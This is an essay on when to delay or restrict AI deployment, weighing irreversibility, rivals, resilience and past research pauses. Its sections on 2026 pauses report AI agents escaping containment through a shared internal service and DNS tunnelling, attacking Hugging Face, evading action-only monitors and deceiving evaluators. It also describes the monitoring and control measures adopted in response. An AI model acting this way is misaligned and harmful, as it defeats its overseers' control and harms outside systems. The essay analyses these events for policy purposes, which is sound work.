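Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, weighed two kinds of irreversibility against each other. When a government makes power companies fit scrubbers to their chimneys, the companies can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be mild. This sunk cost is a reason to wait before regulating. But if pollution stays in the air for decades, that is a reason to regulate early, and Pindyck calls preventing the lasting damage a "sunk benefit".

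In his main model, a government can permanently end emissions of a pollutant. The yearly damage from each ton in the air drifts unpredictably, so people know today's damage but not future damage. In his numerical example, the damage is $20 a ton and ending emissions costs $2 billion. Without uncertainty, the government should act once the damage reaches $16, so it should already have acted. Uncertainty raises that threshold to $32, so the government should wait.

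To get from $16 to $32, Pindyck multiplies by g/(g − 1). When the damage has no upward or downward trend,

g = ½ + √(¼ + 2ρ/σ²),

where ρ is the discount rate and σ measures how much the damage fluctuates from year to year. With ρ at 4% and σ at 20%, g is 2 and so is the multiplier. With σ at 40%, the multiplier is 3.7, and the government should wait until the damage reaches about $60. Irreversible damage has the opposite effect. In the example about 2% of the pollutant disappears each year, and if none of it did, the threshold would fall from $32 to about $21.

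In this model, more uncertainty always means a longer delay before adopting the policy, because adoption commits society to the policy's full cost, while waiting another month adds only a month of emissions. This result holds only if the government cannot relax the policy later. Pindyck thinks such commitments are common, but concedes that treating all of a policy's costs as unrecoverable "may be extreme". In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims adds political inflexibility to the sunk costs and reports that together they often matter more than the irreversibility of environmental damage.

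That finding may not carry over to AI. Waiting a month to act on pollution usually changes little, but if a government waits a month too long to act on AI, a company may already have published a dangerous model's weights.

The running example can include both kinds of irreversible step. Suppose the technology has a 15% chance of being harmful, and everyone learns between the periods whether it is.

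| | Deploy now | Restrict, and lift the restriction if harmless | Restrict permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can withdraw the technology | 11 | 8.5 | 0 |
| People cannot withdraw it | 5 | 8.5 | 0 |

Restricting the technology is the better choice only if people can lift the restriction but cannot withdraw the technology. If they can undo neither, they cannot act on what they learn later, so they should go by today's estimate of the chance of harm, deploying the technology if that chance is below 20% and banning it if the chance is higher.

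### The option to regulate later

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for AEI, Rinehart (2025) uses this reasoning to argue against new AI laws. In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart argues that regulators have a similar option, because they can act now or wait until they know more. A new law should therefore bring enough benefit to make up for the flexibility they lose by passing it.

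He adds that waiting would not leave AI unregulated. More than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents are relevant to AI, and officials can already use consumer protection law and order product recalls.

The argument has the same form as Arrow and Fisher's, with the law in place of the development that destroys a wilderness. It therefore works only if a law is harder to reverse than the deployment it would restrict, and if people will learn something useful while they wait to pass it. Rinehart does not discuss whether people can reverse deployment.

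The evidence on the first premise is mixed. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, notes that governments got industry to replace Midgley's lead additive and Freon, although the substitutes were more expensive at the time. Other technologies proved much harder to replace. Electric cars competed with petrol cars at the start of the twentieth century, and people have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers. Light-water nuclear reactors became dominant because the designers of nuclear submarines chose them, although heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run and probably safer. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, unlike passing a law, which a legislature can repeal.

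Gans nevertheless prefers to make companies pay for harm after it occurs. In the running example, a company that expected to pay for all the damage would subtract 7.5 from the value of each period before deciding to deploy, so the government would not need to ban anything on weak evidence. But his model assumes that people learn about harm only through use and that companies can switch designs freely, which are the conditions most favourable to early deployment. Liability also deters much less when the damage is more than a company could pay.

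As for the second premise, people do learn from watching a technology in use, but a law can also produce information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, asks policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the leading developers. A law requiring companies to report accidents would be fairly easy to repeal, and the reports would help regulators decide whether and how to act later. Rinehart himself writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", which supports such rules. His case is stronger against detailed restrictions that would be hard to remove.

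### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evidence dilemma that arises because AI's capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

An earlier edition, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes, warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 wording adds the risk that governments will be stuck with them. A useless measure does much less damage if the government can drop it a year later, so the dilemma is less severe for reversible measures.

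Deciding whether to slow deployment also doesn't require conclusive data. In the running example, an alarm from a study that sometimes gives false alarms raised the probability of harm to 47%. That is far from proof, but a period of deployment would then lose about 13 on average, and anyone who waited to be 95% sure before acting would accept that loss.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025, several companies added safeguards to new AI models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies still released the models, and they can remove the safeguards if these prove unnecessary.

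### Benefits that people lose for good

In the running example, a period without the technology is an expected loss of 2.5, but for some people the loss is much larger and permanent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, even a short delay could lead to many more deaths.

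Large enough benefits justify immediate deployment even when waiting would answer the question with certainty. In the irreversible example at 15%, the benefit would have to be more than about 13 a period, instead of 10.

However, a delay deprives people only of the benefits they would actually have received. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Patients would have lost little if hospitals had waited for a better tool.

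Delaying an AI model by a year also may not delay a cure by a year. If promising drugs are already waiting for clinical trials, finding more of them a year later may delay few cures. A company that postpones its next model can also leave the current one in use, so doctors and scientists miss only the improvements the next model would have brought.

Amodei himself now wants AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He thinks an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk, and he seems to think that is worth some delay in the cures he hopes for.

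### Rivals who do not slow

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) reported that American laboratories and policymakers feared losing their lead to China if they slowed alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, even though both would prefer stopping together to both continuing.

Anthropic made a similar argument in June. According to Quartz (2026), it said that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation the situation requires. It wanted several leading laboratories in different countries to stop together and be able to check on one another. This would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

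The following case, an illustration made for the running example, shows what a developer achieves by slowing alone. Two companies have the same system, with a 15% chance that it is harmful, and nobody can reverse its deployment. Everyone learns the truth between the periods. If the first company deploys, it serves the whole market and society gets 5. If it waits a period and the rival serves a share k of the market in its place, society gets

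5k + 8.5(1 − k) = 8.5 − 3.5k.

| What the rival does while the first company waits | Value to society | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Also waits | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Serves 40% of the market | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| Serves the whole market | 5 | 0 |
| Serves the whole market with a less safe version (20% chance of harm) | 0 | −5 |

When the rival serves the whole market, the delay preserves no options for society. Just as many people depend on the same system, and the company that delayed has lost its customers without preventing any damage. Even if the rival is small, the delay prevents no damage when a harmful system does its full damage however few people use it.

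The delay still keeps a choice open if the rival needs time to catch up. If research finds answers at a rate of 0.2 a year and the rival is six months behind, the chance of an answer before the rival deploys is about 10%. This is too low to justify a delay in the two-period example, which requires 42%, but high enough if people would use the technology for ten periods afterwards, which requires about 4%. In either case, the answer protects the rival's customers only if it also stops the rival, which it can't do if the company that discovers a serious fault keeps it secret.

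A lone pause might also persuade others to slow. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post, notes that the head of Germany's information security agency called for a German AI safety institute after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and argues that a pause could alarm governments too. In the example, if the rival would otherwise serve everyone with the less safe version, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival also waits is above 59%. If the rival's system is equally safe, any chance that the rival waits is enough for the pause to benefit society, though the company may still lose money.

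In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that companies copy one another's good practices. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is one executive's account of his own company, and it is easier to believe about practices that require little sacrifice from a rival than about giving up the lead.

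The steps that a company can manage alone may be too small to achieve much. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research into more capable models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models remain before AI reaches a dangerous level, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

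Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while governments try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. The pause would keep a deal possible, so it may be useful even if researchers learn little during it. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

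People who disagree about slowing now could still agree to make it possible later. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Lawfare also published a warning that uncertainty about competition law discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety. Ways of checking compliance and clearer legal protection would keep a later slowdown possible without requiring one now.

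### Capability that builds up during a pause

Bostrom warned that AI capability might jump when a pause ends. People would then have less time to adapt than if the same improvements had arrived gradually. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then so limited that using them to study the dangers of powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

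How much a jump matters depends on what researchers learn first. In the irreversible example, suppose a sudden release raises the damage from a harmful technology above 50 a period. If the study during the delay is certain to find the harm, people never suffer this damage and waiting is still worth 8.5. If the study has a 50% chance of finding it, waiting is worse than deploying at once if the damage exceeds about 57. A jump is therefore most worrying when research is weak, which is also when a delay is least useful.

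After a pause, a government could let companies deploy the improved systems gradually. But companies may push hard to release everything at once if they have spent heavily on computing power they could not use.

### Restrictions that outlast their reason

People may keep a restriction even after they learn that a technology is safe. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives as examples bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, which it describes as safer than human drivers. Those who profit from a restriction will probably defend it, and people who would have benefited from the technology may never know what they missed.

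Let z be the chance that a restriction meant for one period stays in force for the second, even though everyone by then knows the technology is harmless. In the irreversible example with a 15% chance of harm, waiting is then worth 8.5(1 − z), which is better than deploying at once as long as z is below about 41%. When the chance of harm is 12%, the limit is only 9%. People who support a delay in a close case therefore need to be confident that the government will end it.

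Some evidence also suggests that restrictions are unlikely to last too long. Steel's examples of supposed overcaution were often mild measures that governments could easily reverse. Companies that expect to profit from a technology also have a strong reason to campaign against restrictions on it, and they bear only part of any harm it causes.

### Making society more resilient

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to prepare society for AI. They accept that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think slower adaptation by people and organisations will limit the pace of change. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

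Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups. The first expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle. They place many AI executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing improvements in capability. The second treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and tries to make AI fit around them. In medicine, for example, the first group might expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and the second might reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient.

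They write that slowing "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts", but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

In the running example, if better preparation reduced the damage from 50 to below about 38 a period, irreversible deployment at a 15% chance of harm would be better than waiting, even for a certain answer. This resilience also helps when a rival refuses to slow down, because reducing the damage by 10 a period is worth 3 over two periods of irreversible deployment, whichever company deploys the system.

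But governments have to pay for the preparation, and they have been reluctant to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges this, although it argues for resilience over measures such as restricting what companies can release. Resilience also has limits, since nobody can recover from extinction.

How much resilience can achieve also depends on how fast AI improves. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. Amodei, by contrast, believes AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build its successors. If he is right, governments may have to slow AI to gain enough time for the reforms Kapoor and colleagues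 want.

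## How quickly past pauses and current AI research have produced answers

People who delay a technology in order to study it are counting on research to answer their question before the delay ends. There are few cases to check this against. Biologists put off some of their own experiments in 1974, and the US government stopped funding others in 2014. In 2026 OpenAI halted training twice and cancelled the release of a model.

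### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

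In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Other work with recombinant DNA continued. The scientists acknowledged acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly anyone had data on the hazards.

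Seven months later, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, banned the most worrying experiments and required weakened bacteria for some others. Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama bred a strain of *E. coli* that could barely survive outside a laboratory.

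By then biologists had learned a good deal about containing the bacteria but little about whether they were dangerous. The most direct test came later, when NIH researchers in a high-security laboratory put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The researchers published this result in 1979, more than four and a half years after the letter, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines that year.

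The moratorium could not have produced this answer, because it ruled out joining animal-virus DNA to bacterial DNA. But it gave people time to write rules for running the experiment safely.

### The gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the disputed experiments make viruses more infectious or more deadly. In 2011, laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but resumed it about a year later.

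In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. Studies of naturally occurring viruses continued.

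Nobody knew how likely a laboratory accident was to start a pandemic, or whether the experiments helped enough with vaccines and disease surveillance to justify that risk. The government commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which reported in 2016. Gryphon found too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes to give a firm probability of an outbreak, so it mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones. In May 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small part of the research needed extra oversight.

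The pause ended in December 2017, after three years and two months, with a rule that the health department must review the most dangerous proposals before anyone funds them. Officials took 19 months, half the length of the pause, to act after the advisers had reported. A delay has to be long enough for officials to act on research as well as for researchers to do it.

The assessment did not settle the dispute. In May 2025 President Trump halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again.

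### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's own accounts, the agents wrote files to an internal service that supplied software components, used it as a shared message board, and reached the internet through it. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026).

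OpenAI now had to find out what other weaknesses its research computers had and how dangerous Astra was, an upcoming model that had taken no part in the attack. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework, for models that can attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

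OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the attack, the company halted research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

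Some safety research stopped too, because it needed the same computers. OpenAI moved safety work into the new, more secure environments first, but on 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting. A pause can slow the research meant to justify it, at least for a while.

The new rules required stronger isolation and much wider monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at each step as it produces text, and send anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. If those checks find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. The detectors can be useful even though nobody can fully explain how the model works, much as a blood test made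 lithium usable.

On 1 September, 25 days after saying that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had them. The answer came from more tests of Astra, which did not depend on halting the training of other models. This finding led OpenAI to release the model with stronger safeguards, though another company might have decided not to release it.

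### The pause of September 2026

According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, an agent that OpenAI was training to search for information found another way to contact outside systems on 20 September. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. OpenAI had not filtered DNS traffic well enough to prevent this.

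OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. If OpenAI classed the alert among its most serious, the job ran for much longer than the August rules allowed.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the halt also covered these models' use of tools. The public versions of ChatGPT kept running. Investigators traced the escape route and blocked it in two independent places.

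OpenAI did not restart the training run. 北京商报 reports that the run's reward system already penalised escapes of this kind, and that OpenAI would start a new run with more measures to keep the model on task. The pause dealt with the gap in DNS filtering, but that alone does not explain why an agent would look for a gap when training penalised such escapes.

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. By 23 October the company had decided that such models would have no internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

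OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, collects the company's rules. Its strongest models now continually test its containment by trying to break out. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies on containment during research because the science does not yet allow it to depend on a model's good behaviour. Like the 1976 guidelines, the new rules allow work to continue while an important question remains unanswered.

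### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which checked whether it stayed within the authorised scope of a task and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

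OpenAI learned from the tests whether the new model would behave at least as well as the old one, and the finding changed its decision. It stopped only the release, so customers could keep using the earlier Astra model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1.

OpenAI's November document says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The tests compared the model with its predecessor and looked for behaviour that OpenAI already knew was a problem. They would have been less likely to find a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

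### Fixing a fault and reducing ignorance

In most of these cases people made faster progress on precautions and known faults than on the uncertainty that had worried them.

| Case | Length | What people fixed or put in place | What they still did not know at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 23 months | Security levels and weakened bacteria | Whether the bacteria could cause disease |
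| Gain-of-function | 38 months | Review before funding | How likely an accident was to start a pandemic |
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks for some training | Isolation and monitoring | What other ways out remained |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Two blocks on the escape route | Whether training could stop models looking for others |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | About 7 weeks to the next model | Release of a different model | What the tests might have missed |

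People can have good reason to be more worried after fixing a fault than they were before it was found. Suppose a company thinks its containment is equally likely to have few weaknesses or many. The chance that one comes to light in a given month is 10% if there are few and 50% if there are many. If one does, the probability that there are many rises from 50% to 83%. The company can fix that weakness within days and still be right to trust its containment less than before.

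A pause to repair something specific can end once people have checked that the repair works. OpenAI could end its pause after 11 days because it knew what it was looking for. Nobody can name a comparable end point for a pause meant to find out how the next model will behave.

In less than three months, OpenAI got much better at noticing escapes. It took a week to learn of the attack on Hugging Face, but only 15 minutes to detect the escape in September. These were different incidents, and a company cannot count escapes it never notices.

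### How fast capability is growing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

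The doubling has sped up. In August 2025, the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's latest figure is equivalent to about 110 days.

At that rate, time horizons would grow by 7% during an 11-day pause if development continued elsewhere. They would grow about 84-fold over the 23 months between Berg's letter and the NIH guidelines, and about 1,500-fold over the length of the gain-of-function pause. The trend probably won't hold exactly for that long. But if governments took three years to assess a current model, very different models would exist by the time they wrote the rules.

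Individual time-horizon estimates are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) points out that METR had few very long tasks in early 2026 and had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A time horizon also measures what a model can do, and doubling it does not double the harm the model might cause.

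METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase is probably due to AI doing research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

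### How fast understanding is growing

Researchers have no measure like the time horizon for how well they understand AI. They do have evidence about particular methods, some of it discouraging.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can check it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this method is getting weaker because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

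The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running untrusted programs. Recent models more often evaded a monitor that checked only their actions. Because the models were told to escape, the test doesn't show how often they would try unprompted. Their improved ability could still slow research, because the institute found that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. With the same budget and staff, researchers could become less likely to find a harm.

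Interpretability research gives more grounds for optimism. For years most researchers assumed that a single neuron, one of the small computing units in a model, usually mixes several unrelated concepts and so means little on its own. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) also found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

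If these results hold for larger models, researchers may have an easier starting point than they thought. But knowing what most of the parts do is different from predicting how they will act together, and the 90% figure does not measure how close anyone is to knowing whether a model would attack an outside company. The results also show that progress can be uneven, since anyone extrapolating from the years when researchers thought neurons were too mixed to interpret would have underestimated what they could learn by re-examining them.

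### Alignment research done by AI

AI might speed up safety research as well as capability research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI agents work on ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and the agents reduced all ten. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

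Each of these failures came with a measure, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. AI appears to be good at fixing known faults like these. Deciding which questions are worth answering is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

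Random guessing would match the experts on 60% of 92 pairs about one time in 30, so even the best score is weak evidence of good judgement. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, which suggests that this ability is not simply improving along with models' other abilities.

METR found something similar when its staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). New evaluations are one of the main ways to discover a harm that nobody has yet looked for. On present evidence, AI speeds up fixing measurable faults more than searching for unknown ones, although a delay under ignorance mostly requires searching for unknown faults.

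Even a general speed-up might not help if AI also shortens the time between models. Consider an illustration of this, separate from the studies above. Research produces an answer about a model at a rate of r a year, and developers replace the model, making the answer useless, at a rate of u a year. The chance that the answer arrives before the replacement is

r / (r + u).

| Answers a year (r) | Replacements a year (u) | Chance the answer comes first |
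|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 9% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% |

Doubling both rates leaves the chance at 9%. Slowing development to one replacement every two years raises it to 29% without any improvement in research. The illustration is too pessimistic in one respect, because much of what people learn about one model applies to the next. For example, the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found for small models may well be useful for larger ones, though someone would have to check.

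### Estimating research speed from so few cases

These cases give only rough and widely differing estimates of research speed, which the models in earlier sections use. The test of bacteria in mice appeared about 4.6 years after Berg's letter, which suggests a rate of roughly 0.2 answers a year. OpenAI took 25 days to decide whether Astra had critical capabilities, which suggests about 15 a year. The gain-of-function pause produced no firm estimate of the risk in more than three years, which would be unsurprising at any rate below about 0.9 answers a year.

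The recombinant DNA figure gives an 18% chance of an answer within a year, well short of the 42% needed to justify a one-period delay in the running example, while the Astra figure makes an answer almost certain. The two figures come from research on different questions. OpenAI asked what one model could do, and had the model available to test. The biologists asked what a new class of organisms might do to human health, when nobody had permission to make the ones that mattered most.

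A single waiting time is weak evidence of how quickly even similar questions will be answered. If answers arrive at random at a constant rate, a wait of 4.6 years gives a 95% confidence interval for that rate of about 0.006 to 0.8 answers a year. This corresponds to a chance of about 0.5% to 55% of getting an answer within one year.

These pauses are also not a random sample. OpenAI stopped because its models had escaped and it had faults to repair, so its pauses probably achieved more than a typical two-week halt would. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. The gain-of-function pause may have achieved less than a typical pause would, because governments tend to step in after scientists have failed to agree.

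It is also hard to know what people would have learned without stopping. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken out and reached real systems. The two companies affected had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic already had these records and did not need to halt anything to review them. The newspaper adds that Anthropic then moved about 150 engineers into security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, so it did slow down somewhat after learning of the problem.

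To make a better estimate, people would need to write down, before a pause begins, what they want to find out and what result would change their decision. Someone could then count how many of these questions had answers when the pause ended. None of the five cases began with such a list, although the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed came close, since OpenAI had a standard and was willing to cancel a release over it.

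## Policies between full release and a ban

A government can write down its questions about a technology in advance and make wider use depend on the answers. Health services do something like this when they decide which treatments to provide. They often have to decide just as a drug reaches the market, when there is least evidence about it, but they have options besides accepting or refusing it.

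### Four decisions about a new treatment

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies*, describe four decisions open to a health service:

- Approve. Patients can have the treatment, and the health service asks for no more research.
- Approve with research. Patients can have the treatment while researchers study it.
- Allow only in research. Only patients who take part in a suitable study can have it.
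- Reject. The health service neither provides the treatment nor asks for research, though it may reconsider later.

In this framework, a treatment is cost-effective only if it adds more health than the same money would have produced elsewhere. Officials work through seven questions to choose between the four decisions.

1. Is the treatment likely to be cost-effective?
2. Would approval commit significant costs that nobody could recover later?
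3. Does more research look worthwhile?
4. Could researchers do that research after approval, and could they do it without approval?
5. Will time settle other uncertainties, such as future prices or the arrival of better treatments?
6. Would the benefits of the research exceed its costs?
7. Would the benefits of approving now exceed what approval would sacrifice?

Officials often don't need to work through every question. If a cheap treatment has large and well-proven benefits, they can approve it after question 3. Question 6 covers the same issue in more detail, because by then officials have considered how likely anyone is to do the study, how long it would take and how much uncertainty would remain. For example, if a treatment's price will fall sharply just before the study's results are due, it may be better to approve the treatment and decide about research later.

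### Holding back a treatment that will probably help

Claxton and colleagues conclude that cost-effectiveness is necessary but not sufficient for approval. To see why, suppose in the running example that the chance of harm is 15%, and that research costs 1 and gives a conclusive answer before the second period. The table shows what each decision is worth over both periods.

| Decision | Withdrawal is free and research can continue after approval | Withdrawal is free but approval ends the research | Nobody can withdraw the technology |
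|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Approve with research | 10 | Not possible | 4 |
| Only in research | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, immediate approval would help present patients at the expense of future ones. Once everyone can have a treatment, doctors may consider it unethical to give half the patients in a trial something else. If the study had only some chance of exposing the harm, that chance would have to be above 58% to justify holding the treatment back, compared with 42% when research was free.

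In the right-hand column, researchers could continue their work after approval, but nobody could use what they found. Few medical decisions are this extreme, but many commit some money that can't be recovered. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner that should last ten years, and officials spread its price evenly over the patients expected to use it. If they withdraw approval after three years, 70% of the price will have been assigned to patients who will never use the scanner.

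The treatment itself can also have high costs at the start and health gains that arrive over many years. Whether this is a reason to wait depends partly on the disease, because a patient with a chronic condition can often put off treatment until researchers know more, while a patient with an acute one cannot.

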